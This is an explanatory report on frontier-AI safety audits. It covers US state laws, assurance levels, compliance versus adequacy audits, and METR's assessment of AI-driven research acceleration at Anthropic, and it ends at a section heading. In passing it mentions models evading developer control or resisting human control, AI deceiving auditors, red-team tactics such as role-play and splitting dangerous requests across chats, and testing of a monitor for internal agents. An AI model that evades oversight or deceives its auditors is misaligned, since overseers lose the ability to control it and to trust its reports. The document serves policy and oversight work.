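# Frontier-Model Safety Audits and How They Fit with AI Developers' Other Legal Obligations

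## What a frontier-model safety audit is

In a frontier-model safety audit, an outside party examines how a developer of the most capable AI models manages the risks those models pose. The auditor reviews non-public evidence, such as internal test results, security records and interviews with staff, and reports whether the developer's claims are true, whether its practices meet a standard, or both. Financial auditors do much the same with a company's accounts.

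Outside groups have tested AI models for some years, usually at the developer's invitation and on its terms, but no US state required a safety audit until Illinois enacted a law in July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) puts the start of that requirement at January 2028. Until then, no US statute requires a frontier developer to admit a safety auditor.

### The terms in the laws

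New York and Illinois borrowed most of their vocabulary from California. In all three states, a frontier model is a foundation model whose training used more than 10^26 computing operations (single pieces of arithmetic, such as one multiplication). A foundation model is a general-purpose model that is trained on broad data and that people can adapt to many different tasks. The models behind general chatbots are examples, while a program that only reads X-rays is too specialized to count.

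California's SB 53, reproduced in full in AGORA's archive of AI policy documents as *California SB 53* (2025), adds up the operations used in the original training run and in any later training the developer does on the model. A model that starts just below the threshold can therefore cross it through further training.

Computing power is only a stand-in for what a model can do. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) instead defines the frontier by capability. A system belongs to it if its performance on a broad set of benchmarks is no more than a year behind the best. The paper argues that capability is closer to the actual risk, which seems right. A test based on computing power is cruder, but it lets a developer work out before training whether the law will cover its model. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 2027,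 whether to update the state's definition.

A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model. Most of the demanding duties fall on *large* frontier developers, which had more than $500 million in gross revenue, together with their affiliates, in the previous calendar year. A smaller company that crosses California's computing threshold must still publish a basic report on each new model and report serious incidents, but it need not publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would count spending on AI development as well as revenue, which would cover a company that spends billions but has little revenue.

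Model weights are the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how a model turns an input into an output. A thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards, so all of these laws address the security of weights.

A developer's plan for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk from its models is called a frontier AI framework. California's law requires the framework to address ten topics, including the thresholds at which the developer considers a capability dangerous, the protection of unreleased weights, and the risks of using a model inside the company before anyone outside has access to it. The developer largely decides what to promise on each topic, so an auditor may be checking the company against a standard that the company wrote.

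"Catastrophic risk" is narrower in these statutes than in ordinary speech. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
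- carry out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evade the control of its developer or user.

A chatbot that gives bad medical advice to thousands of people falls outside this definition, both because the injuries come from separate incidents and because bad advice is not on the list.

Some accounts give 100 casualties where others give 50. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing that July, records the higher number in a draft of the bill. Levi and colleagues also attribute it to New York's RAISE Act. But New York amended that act in March 2026, and according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, the two states now use the same definition of catastrophic risk. The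 100-person figure for New York probably comes from the text before the amendment.

### Evaluation, verification, red-teaming and audit

People use these four words loosely, and a company that announces that outsiders "tested" its model could mean any of them. Suppose a developer says that it checked before release whether its model would help someone make a biological weapon, and that its safeguards refuse at least 99 percent of such requests.

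An evaluation measures something, such as how often a model refuses dangerous requests. An evaluator might send the model 2,000 such requests and count the refusals. If the model refuses 1,960, the result is 98 percent, and the evaluator's job is done. Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" broadly, for any activity that measures or analyzes the properties of a model, a system or the organization that runs it.

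Verification is narrower and establishes whether a particular claim is true. Here the verifier would check whether the developer ran its test before the release, whether it tested the version that customers received, and whether the result was 99 percent. A new measurement of 98 percent would count against the claim. But a verifier might also settle the question from dated logs, without sending the model any requests.

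In red-teaming, testers act as attackers. They try disguised requests, role-play and chains of innocent-looking questions to get a dangerous answer past the safeguards. The average refusal rate matters little to them, because an attacker needs only one method that works reliably, and a model that refuses 99.9 percent of plain requests may still be vulnerable to one. If the testers find nothing, that is only weak evidence that the model is safe, because another team with more time might have found a method that works.

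An audit can draw on all of this. Brundage and colleagues describe it as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organization's activities, records, technologies and claims to assure others that the information is accurate or that the organization meets the applicable standards. In the example, the auditor would compare the 99 percent claim with the commitments in the developer's framework, read the test records, and perhaps commission a new evaluation. The auditor would also ask the people who approved the release who decided that 99 percent was enough and what happened the last time a model fell short. The auditor then signs a conclusion for readers who will not see the evidence.

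So an evaluation and an audit can give opposite results. A model may do well on every test while the auditor finds that managers skipped a promised review. Or a developer may fully comply with a weak framework and get a clean audit report for a dangerous model. To address the second problem, the FRONTIER Act separates an audit of compliance from an assessment of whether the safeguards are adequate. Audits also differ in how much the auditor checks directly and how much depends on the developer's word. Brundage and colleagues propose a scale of four assurance levels to describe this difference.

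### Why outsiders want audits

Developers already test their own models, some extensively. Brundage and colleagues object that the company deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release is also trying to beat its competitors to market. That pressure can lead to requests that the safety team narrow a test or sign off early. Staff who work closely together may also develop the same blind spots.

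Publishing more would help only in part, because some of the evidence should stay secret. A detailed account of a safeguard would help someone who wants to break it, and developers withhold some details of their weapons-related threat scenarios for that reason. Companies use some models only internally, so outsiders cannot test them. Company staff can see the evidence but have a stake in the conclusion, while most outside researchers, who have no such stake, see only the public product. Developers that grant deeper access usually do so through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and they can influence the assessment's timing and scope and what the assessor publishes.

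The case for audits is also commercial. A hospital or bank that wants to use a frontier model can't easily investigate the developer on its own, and a shared audit would spare each customer from having to try. Insurers have a similar problem. Without an outside check, a careless developer can make the same safety claims as a careful one while spending much less on safety.

As evidence that safety audits would work, Brundage and colleagues point to tests that the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, two government bodies, ran on models before release. The testers found safety problems, and the developers fixed them. This is decent evidence for outside testing of models but weaker evidence for audits of whole companies, since even the best current assessments, by the paper's own account, lack features that are standard in older industries. Several co-authors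 also work for organizations that assess AI developers or might do so, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions. This gives them an interest in the paper's conclusion, though their case may still be sound.

The main doubt about outside audits is technical, and an auditor's independence does not resolve it. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), an explainer from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights nonprofit, says that outside assessors could reduce conflicts of interest and bring in wider expertise, but warns that evaluations often fail to measure what their designers intend. It adds that experts disagree about which risks matter most and how they might arise.

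### From voluntary testing to a legal duty

Outside testing and published frameworks both began without any law requiring them. In 2024, California's legislature tried to make audits compulsory with SB 1047, a bill by state Senator Scott Wiener. The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (California Legislature, 2024), as the bill was formally titled, would have required developers to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2026 and give the auditor access to unredacted documents. The auditor's report, signed by the lead auditor, would have covered the developer's steps to comply, any failures, and its internal controls, including whether senior staff had real authority over compliance. The developer would have published a redacted copy and shown the state attorney general the full one on request. The auditor would probably have had to judge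 whether the safeguards were good enough, not just check paperwork, because the audit covered compliance with a section requiring developers to take reasonable care against disasters such as mass casualties from a biological weapon.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. He agreed that the state needed safety rules but objected to a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". In 2025 Wiener introduced SB 53, a less demanding bill about transparency. In July the Assembly committee added a yearly audit of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, starting in 2030 to give the small auditing industry time to grow. The committee's September analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), lists the audit requirement among the provisions that legislators dropped to address opponents' concerns. The law that California enacted that month requires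 large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but apparently doesn't require them to use any. Illinois enacted the first audit mandate on July 6, 2026. The audit clause in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* closely follows SB 1047's in places, including the requirement for the lead auditor's signature.

### Four kinds of obligation

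A frontier developer faces four kinds of rules at once, and an audit bears on each differently. They are duties in AI statutes, voluntary commitments, non-binding government advisories, and general laws that authorities or injured people invoke after harm or deception.

AI statutes impose duties on companies because they develop frontier models, even if nothing has gone wrong. California's duties are in force, and New York's begin in January 2027. A large developer must publish a framework and follow it, report critical safety incidents by a deadline, and refrain from retaliating against whistleblowers. In *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for staff at AI companies, Kodama and Chen (2026) stress that the framework legally binds the developer that wrote it. In California, each failure to comply with it can cost the developer up to $1 million.

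Companies' voluntary commitments include giving government testers early access to a model and the White House accord of September 2026. The distinction between voluntary and binding is less clear in Europe. Signing the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is optional, but the AI Act is binding, and Kodama and Chen note that a company that declines to sign the Code, as Meta did, must show that it complies with the Act some other way.

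An advisory is a notice in which a government agency, often a cybersecurity agency, warns of a threat or recommends a practice. The agency normally can't punish those who ignore it, but lawmakers can give official guidance legal force by referring to it in a statute. California's SB 53, for example, lets the state's Office of Emergency Services accept a federal guidance document in place of the state's own incident-reporting rules if the federal standards are at least roughly as strict. A developer that chooses to follow the federal document and then fails to meet its standards has broken California law.

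General laws have no threshold of 10^26 operations. Consumer protection statutes forbid unfair or deceptive business practices by small app companies and frontier developers alike, and people injured by a product can sue under ordinary liability rules. The thousands of users with bad medical advice would have to seek a remedy under these laws. Compliance with an AI statute doesn't necessarily protect a company from such claims. The duties in SB 1047 would have been "cumulative with any other duties or obligations imposed under other law", so a clean audit would not have excused a developer from its other legal obligations. Brundage and colleagues do expect audits to help companies in court as evidence that they took reasonable care, though they describe the standard of care for deploying frontier AI as unsettled.

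## What an auditor checks, and against what standard

In a compliance audit, the auditor checks whether a developer did what its own framework or the law requires. In an adequacy assessment, the auditor checks whether the developer's measures are good enough to control the risk. Adequacy is much harder to judge because the auditor needs a view on how much risk is acceptable.

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) explains how an outsider could check whether a developer complies with its safety framework, and leaves the framework's adequacy to separate research. The paper uses the word "review" because the checks it has in view are voluntary and "audit" usually implies a more formal process that gives more assurance. Illinois's mandate also concerns compliance, which is why *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business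 and Human Rights, 2026) describes the mandate as relatively modest.

### One promise, checked both ways

Suppose a developer makes this promise in its framework: "Before we release a new model to the public, we will test whether it gives significant help to people trying to make biological weapons. If it does, we will add appropriate safeguards before release." The developer gives its new model 300 multiple-choice questions about virology, and the model gets 61 percent right. The developer counts anything above 70 percent as significant help, so it releases the model.

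A compliance auditor looks for a dated test log, confirms that the developer tested the version it released, and checks that the people who approved the release had seen the test score. The developer passes if all three are in order.

Someone assessing adequacy would find from the same records that the developer kept its promise but that the promise was too weak. The test used multiple-choice questions, which measure what a model knows, but an attacker may mostly need help fixing laboratory steps that keep failing. The testers asked each question only once and without the web search that customers get. Some of the wrong answers were refusals, so an attacker who got around the refusals would have a more capable model than the score suggests. Nobody recorded why the limit is 70 percent. The promise also covers only public release, but staff had already been using the model for four months by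 then, and a thief could have copied its weights during that time.

Conversely, a developer that promised to test a model before release but tested it two days afterward broke its promise, even if the test was excellent and showed that the model was harmless.

In practice the two jobs overlap, because somebody has to decide what "significant help" and "appropriate safeguards" mean. Homewood and colleagues describe three ways to handle this. The reviewer can apply the framework as written, translate it into specific controls and check each one, or translate it into processes and grade how mature each one is. For the invented promise, the controls might include a threshold that the developer fixes before the test and a technical block on release until two named officers sign. But the promise doesn't include a threshold fixed in advance, so whoever adds one makes a small judgment about adequacy.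 It therefore matters a good deal whether the developer or the auditor writes the list of controls.

### Which risks, and how much of the company

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to do both jobs across four categories of risk:

- intentional misuse, such as cyberattacks, weapons development, fraud and the production of child sexual abuse material
- unintended system behavior, from an agent that permanently deletes critical files to a model that resists human control
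- information security, including the theft of weights or customer data and the sabotage of a model
- emergent social phenomena, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, AI-induced psychosis and the facilitation of self-harm.

This is much wider than "catastrophic risk" in the state laws. The paper compares its categories with what companies and lawmakers already cover:

| Risk category | Company policies | California and New York laws | EU Code of Practice |
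| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intentional misuse | Partly | Partly | Fully |
| Unintended system behavior | Partly | Partly | Fully |
| Information security | Fully | Fully | Fully |
| Emergent social phenomena | Partly | Not at all | Partly |

An auditor checking only compliance with the California law would therefore have no reason to look at emotional dependence, unless the developer had chosen to cover it in its framework.

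Brundage and colleagues tested the list against the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of harms involving AI. The four categories covered every incident except those that involved no frontier system, such as self-driving car accidents, and those that did little harm. This is a reasonable check on everyday harms but a weaker one on catastrophes, because past incidents can't show whether the list omits something that has never happened. By design, the paper also leaves out slow, society-wide effects, such as people losing skills they hand over to AI.

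The paper's other main requirement is that auditors judge the whole company. An auditor can be right about one model and still mislead readers about the developer, which the paper calls an abstraction error. It describes four ways to make this error, and the biological-weapons test could involve all four.

An audit of a single model can miss risks. A developer usually runs many models at once, including research versions and special builds for particular customers, and the auditor may examine only the safest one. Engineers may relax a filter a week after the audit, which changes the risk without changing the model. Safe parts can also combine into something unsafe, as when a user splits a dangerous project into harmless-looking questions and asks them in separate chats. And a company may guard its public product well but store the model's weights carelessly.

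Brundage and colleagues therefore ask the lead auditor to look at models and systems, computing hardware, and governance together. Hardware matters because a developer that can't account for a large share of its computing power may have trained a model the auditor has never heard of, or may not know what its own staff are doing. Governance covers who makes the decisions, who wrote the documents the auditor is reading, and what those people stood to gain.

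There is a strong case for examining the whole company, though doing so makes an audit far bigger. The paper allows a single audit to cover less, provided that audits together cover everything and each auditor states what their audit left out.

### The four assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which measure how thoroughly the auditor looked, not how safe the developer is. An audit at the highest level could in principle establish with near certainty that a developer had followed a framework, even if that framework was useless.

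AAL-1 (limited assurance) typically takes a few weeks and covers one system. The auditor can query several versions of the model, read its chain of thought (the intermediate reasoning it writes before an answer) and switch some safety filters on and off. The developer also supplies an organization chart, some internal information about the system, and signed statements about how it trained the model. The auditor takes most of this at face value. For the biological-weapons promise, an auditor at this level could run a separate test and report that three weeks of testing found no dangerous help. The auditor could not rule out that a more skilled tester would have found some, or that the developer has a more dangerous model it hasn't mentioned. The paper concedes that some other industries wouldn't call this an audit at all.

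At AAL-2 (moderate assurance), the auditor spends months on the audit and relies mainly on direct evidence. The developer gives partial access to the model's workings, such as the scores the model assigns to possible next words, along with samples of usage logs and records of computing use, past incidents and release decisions. The auditor interviews staff in several departments, repeats some of the company's tests, and confirms that the audited model is the one customers are using. These checks are enough to catch sloppiness or selective reporting, such as running five tests and reporting only the best two. An auditor could conclude that the biological test gave the result the company reported and that managers followed the release procedure. These conclusions still depend on the samples being typical and on nobody actively deceiving the auditor.

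An AAL-3 audit, which is meant to provide high assurance, is continuous. The lead auditor stays for years, has full access to every model, and may examine any system or decision. Automated monitoring checks for changes in the models and for undisclosed training, and a certificate is no longer valid once something important changes. The auditor can then say that the company has carried out no hidden training run above an agreed size. This conclusion still requires trust in the monitoring equipment, the hardware supply chain, and the honesty and competence of at least one auditor. When the stakes are very high, a reader who expects the company to exploit any opening would want more assurance than this.

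At AAL-4, very high assurance, auditors assume that the company is trying to deceive them and has plenty of money and skill. Several independent teams make unannounced inspections, take sample hardware apart to look for tampering, and offer bounties to whistleblowers. They also use logs that nobody can alter without leaving a trace. This approach is modeled on arms control, and the paper suggests that the United States and China might need such audits to verify an agreement on AI safety. Even so, auditors could miss a new method of evasion or an unknown flaw in the cryptography.

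The paper estimates, with high uncertainty, that AAL-1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year. These are small sums for a company with more than $500 million in revenue, so money is probably not the main obstacle.

Brundage and colleagues judged in January 2026 that AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible, technically or organizationally, for three reasons. The hardest to address is completeness, because an auditor at these levels has to know that nothing important is missing, yet an employee can disable a safety feature in moments or carry weights out of a data center on a USB stick. Methods for proving how a company used its computing hardware could help, but they need more research.

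Secrecy is another obstacle, because the evidence that would convince an outsider is often what a thief would want. Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique, may eventually let a company prove a statement about its model without revealing anything else about it. They still take too much computation for a frontier model, and researchers have demonstrated a related method of confidential testing only on a small language model.

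The last difficulty is that an audit's conclusion may not stay true, because developers change their systems constantly. Experts haven't agreed on how large a change should trigger a new examination. The paper also predicted in January that auditors would eventually have to guard against deception by the AI systems themselves, though probably not for at least a few months.

They recommended AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They expected AAL-2 to be achievable by mid-2026 and thought that, if serious investment began soon, AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year. A revised version of the paper keeps the four levels and those dates.

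The paper describes METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report as one of the first AAL-1 audits. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Miles Brundage's organization, AVERI, is mainly a think tank that promotes frontier audits, but Brundage mentioned plans for pilot audits in *The Launch of AVERI*. It isn't clear that anyone has since published an audit graded AAL-2 or higher. In October 2026, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* still described the scope of AAL-2 and above as the broadest its authors knew of in the literature.

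### The missing yardstick

Financial auditors rely on accounting rules, which define a correct financial statement, and auditing standards, which set out how the auditor must check it. AI safety has few equivalents of either.

According to Levi and colleagues, the Illinois auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In finance, similar wording refers to how the audit is conducted. So even if the AI industry soon agreed on auditing standards, they might not define what a developer must do to be safe. Brundage and colleagues note that existing regulations contain few substantive safety standards and mostly require companies to have some kind of policy.

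The closest thing to an auditing standard is AEF-1, published by the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organizations. Brundage and colleagues call it the first set of standards for frontier AI evaluation. AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose who they are, what they examined, any limits the developer placed on their access and publications, and any conflicts of interest. Their pay may not depend on the result. These rules help readers decide whether to trust an evaluator, but they don't set a limit on how much help a model may give someone with a biological weapon.

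ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers how an organization manages AI. It requires policies, assigned responsibilities, risk assessments and regular improvement, and companies that meet it can be certified. Some specialist firms already audit against it, but Homewood and colleagues note that these firms mostly know products built on AI models and have less experience with frontier models themselves. The standard sets no limits on dangerous capabilities, so a developer could assess risk in an orderly way, hold the certificate, and still set far too high a limit on the help its models may give with biological weapons.

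The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 and a supplement on generative AI in 2024. The supplement suggests ways to reduce risks such as AI help with chemical and biological weapons. Both documents are voluntary, and neither sets a threshold for passing an audit. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tests models and works on measurement methods. Under its earlier name, the US AI Safety Institute, it also drafted guidance on managing the risk that powerful models will be misused. An auditor could use much of that draft to decide what to look for, but would still have to judge whether a developer's safeguards are sufficient.

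AVERI's main contribution is its set of assurance levels. The paper presents these as preliminary sketches and leaves a more rigorous specification to future policy research on how to design an oversight body for auditors.

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) offers a prototype rating scale that covers both the system and the assessor's access to it. The lowest of the four ratings means that the assessor had too little access to judge. The second means that the system fell short of the industry's baseline expectations, the third that it met them without evidence of best practice, and the highest that it met both standards. Assessors rate each stage of the system's life, and the lowest of these ratings becomes the overall rating, so good testing can't make up for careless deployment. This rule is sensible, and it's useful to distinguish insufficient access from poor results.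 But the ratings depend on experts agreeing on the baseline, and they often disagree about it for frontier risks.

Older fields have not supplied a standard either. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* quotes the 2026 revision of guidance from what it considers the most mature discipline in risk management. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving".

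The technology trade groups NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress cited this gap in opposing the Illinois bill. They argued that an audit requirement was premature without certified auditors, established methods or accepted safety standards. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights replied that developers and auditors have until 2028 to prepare, and that the requirement will itself prompt people to write standards. This reply is fairly convincing for compliance audits, where much of the work is checking records against promises. It is less convincing for judging adequacy, because a deadline can encourage auditors to agree on how to sample test logs but won't produce the evidence needed to decide whether a model that scores 70 percent on a virology test is dangerous.

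### Do compliance audits reward vague promises?

If auditors check developers only against their own commitments, a developer can make the audit easier by promising less. Legal penalties for breaking a framework strengthen that incentive, giving company lawyers good reason to change "will" to "may" before publication. Homewood and colleagues found such language in real frameworks. Anthropic's 2025 policy said the company "may" seek outside expert input before its final decisions on capabilities and safeguards, a commitment that no auditor could find it had broken. Google DeepMind wrote that it expected its concrete security measures to change substantially, without explaining how it would choose new ones. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* still urged Google DeepMind to make the thresholds in its framework measurable.

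Precise promises may tempt a developer to distort its tests instead of stretching the wording. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* recounts why Anthropic dropped binding commitments from the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said that the old version created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". A compliance auditor has a fair chance of catching a test that staff skipped or misreported, but much less chance of catching a generous reading of an ambiguous result.

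Defenders of compliance audits can answer that even an imperfect promise is worth more when somebody checks it. Homewood and colleagues cite research in which employees performed better when they expected an audit, and note that staff sometimes tell an outside reviewer about problems they had kept from senior managers. This evidence comes from other settings, so a similar effect at AI developers is a plausible guess.

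The same paper suggests ways to make the promises firmer. Developers could replace optional language with if-then commitments, which name a condition and the action that must follow. The invented promise might become: "If the model scores above 50 percent on this test, we will not release it until two outside biologists have examined the safeguards." Reviewers could also be required to list every commitment too vague to check and report that they were unable to determine compliance. This would do much to meet the objection if the list is public, because outsiders need it to distinguish a developer that kept demanding promises from one that made empty ones.

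Even in California, where the law has been in force for most of a year, it is still unsettled how much detail a regulator should demand. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing that law, lists the level of detail in frameworks among the early choices that will shape how the state manages AI risks for years.

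## How an audit is carried out, and how far its findings can be trusted

In an outside assessment, the developer and the assessors first agree on a question. The developer then opens some of its records, the assessors test and check what they can, and the developer reads the draft before publication. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a good example because it describes METR's process as well as its result, including what METR was unable to publish. METR was trying to establish a fact that a compliance auditor might well need, but it wasn't checking whether Anthropic had complied with its framework, and no law required the assessment.

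### Agreeing on the question

According to the Associated Press report *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), METR asked whether Anthropic's internal capabilities were growing faster than before and how much of any acceleration came from AI. Both questions reflect a worry about a feedback loop in which AI speeds up research, which helps produce a better model that speeds up research again, and safety work may not keep pace.

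The questions also match a threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as described in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). (Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.) Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. So it matters a good deal whether the answer is 1.5 or 2, even though the quantity is very hard to measure.

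A narrow question keeps an audit manageable but can leave out important matters. The original plan for METR's assessment of Anthropic included a check of how the company divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. Anthropic dropped that check midway, according to *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary of the assessment by the news site Bot Mutiny. METR had not yet reached any conclusion, so Anthropic wasn't hiding a finding, but it presumably already knew the answer, which readers still don't have. A mandatory audit would be worth much less if the developer could cancel parts of it like this.

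### Getting access

METR's team worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. Bot Mutiny estimates the team at about two and a half full-time people, which comes to roughly half a year of one person's work over the eleven weeks. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed data on headcount and on how staff used AI.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of the other internal data. The list includes metrics from pretraining (the initial training on a huge body of text) and reinforcement learning (later training that rewards success at tasks), along with the computing power used in each area. METR also saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, the company's analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work, and forecasts for a future model.

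This was more than METR had expected, though *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary on the assessment, points out that Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models. The work resembles AAL-2, the moderate level on Brundage and colleagues' scale, in its use of internal records and interviews, but an AAL-2 auditor would also repeat some of the company's tests. METR might not have noticed if Anthropic had recorded a benchmark score wrongly.

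Even so, the access made a difference. The scores of unreleased models make it hard to maintain that progress jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos model, and otherwise continued at its old rate. Mowshowitz argues that someone who looks only at released models could still say this. METR also learned when each model became available to most employees, so it could put unreleased models on the same timeline as released ones.

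Other reviews draw on far less information. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, used only the internal version of that report and called their review "relatively lightweight". They could judge whether Anthropic's argument was coherent, but not whether the underlying records supported it.

### Keeping the developer's secrets safe

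Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes giving evaluators deep access to information that the company won't publish, such as training details. An auditor who takes copies of this material creates another place it could be stolen from.

Attackers already target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models and used up a substantial amount of METR's credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had accidentally left exposed. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security afterward.

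Requiring auditors to read the most sensitive records on the developer's own machines and take away only their notes probably reduces the risk of theft. But it also lets the developer see which files interest the auditors, and the auditors may be unable to redo a calculation months later when someone challenges it.

### Measuring the speed-up

An assessor's tests depend on the question being asked. Bot Mutiny describes a three-week exercise, reported by METR in October 2026, in which researchers from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had deep access inside OpenAI to test the system that monitors its internal AI agents. OpenAI told the researchers it had patched the problems affecting its live system, but METR has not verified this. At Anthropic, METR mostly analyzed numbers the company had already collected.

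The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many benchmarks. A single benchmark is a poor guide to long-run progress because its score stops rising once models get nearly everything right. A combined index can add harder benchmarks when that happens. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores rose before and after October 2025 and found that the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one. For example, a rise of 10 points a year before that date and 19 points in the year after it would give this ratio. Chan and Huamani report that this means Anthropic made about as much benchmark progress in one year as in the previous two.

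The ratio depends heavily on how one does the analysis:

| Estimated speed-up | What the figure covers |
| --- | --- |
| 1.9 times | METR's main analysis of the index |
| 1.5 to 2.8 times | The 95 percent confidence interval, which covers only uncertainty in each model's score |
| 1.1 to 2.9 times | Alternative choices in the analysis, such as how the difficulty of tasks is distributed |
| 1.4 times | An analysis that includes models from all developers |
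| About 2 times | METR's overall judgment, which also draws on unpublished evidence |

METR added that it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. According to Brinsa, the range from 1.1 to 2.9 is more troubling than the confidence interval because most of the alternative analyses fit the data about equally well. METR also offered two possible explanations for the drop to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would weaken the finding by making later progress look faster than it was. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does, which would not weaken the finding.

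The published benchmark evidence supports "faster than before" fairly well, but "twice as fast" less well. Accepting that figure partly means trusting METR's reading of evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen, and METR's team was not unanimous.

The estimate also applies only to well-specified tasks, which a program or another model can grade. One example is fixing a bug so that a set of tests passes. Progress could be slower on less well-specified tasks, such as deciding which research project deserves the next three months.

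METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the speed-up by October 2026, but thought other factors had probably mattered a lot in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher told METR that AI had led people to try many ideas they would once have skipped because each took a day or two to implement. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls, where people voted with emoji, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

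A factor of 12 for individuals and 2 for the company may look contradictory, but Cotra shows how both could be true. A model's capability depends on how much compute goes into training and how efficiently the developer uses it. If growth in compute has not sped up, efficiency must improve at perhaps two to three times its old rate for overall progress to double. Finding those efficiencies takes both researchers' labor and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so that

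research output = √(labor × experimental compute).

With experimental compute held fixed, tripling output then takes nine times the labor, and doubling it takes four times. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises the requirement to perhaps ten times. This is close to the staff's 12, but the match only mildly supports METR's estimate, because the formula is a simplifying assumption and people are bad at judging their own productivity.

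Cotra concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. On November 10, five days after METR published, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based that conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

### Checking the company's own analysis

An auditor also has to check the developer's arguments, because a sound conclusion can rest on a bad argument. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) agreed with that conclusion but found that the report's evidence did not establish it.

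The evidence included a survey of how staff used the model. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and the way Anthropic had framed the questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no". METR's larger objection was that Anthropic had considered full automation but overlooked that AI might speed up research substantially before fully automating it. METR accepted the conclusion mainly because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own evaluations and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field.

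Anthropic published another risk report in August. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out on the same day as the acceleration assessment. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold and that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

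METR had also read a private version of the report, and Brinsa describes how it differed from the public one. The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, which the company thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it also said that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

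The public sentence agreed with Anthropic's best estimate, so an auditor who only compared the two would have passed it. But the sentence left readers more confident than the company was that the number was below 2. METR could see this only because it had the private version.

### Corrections, redactions and publication

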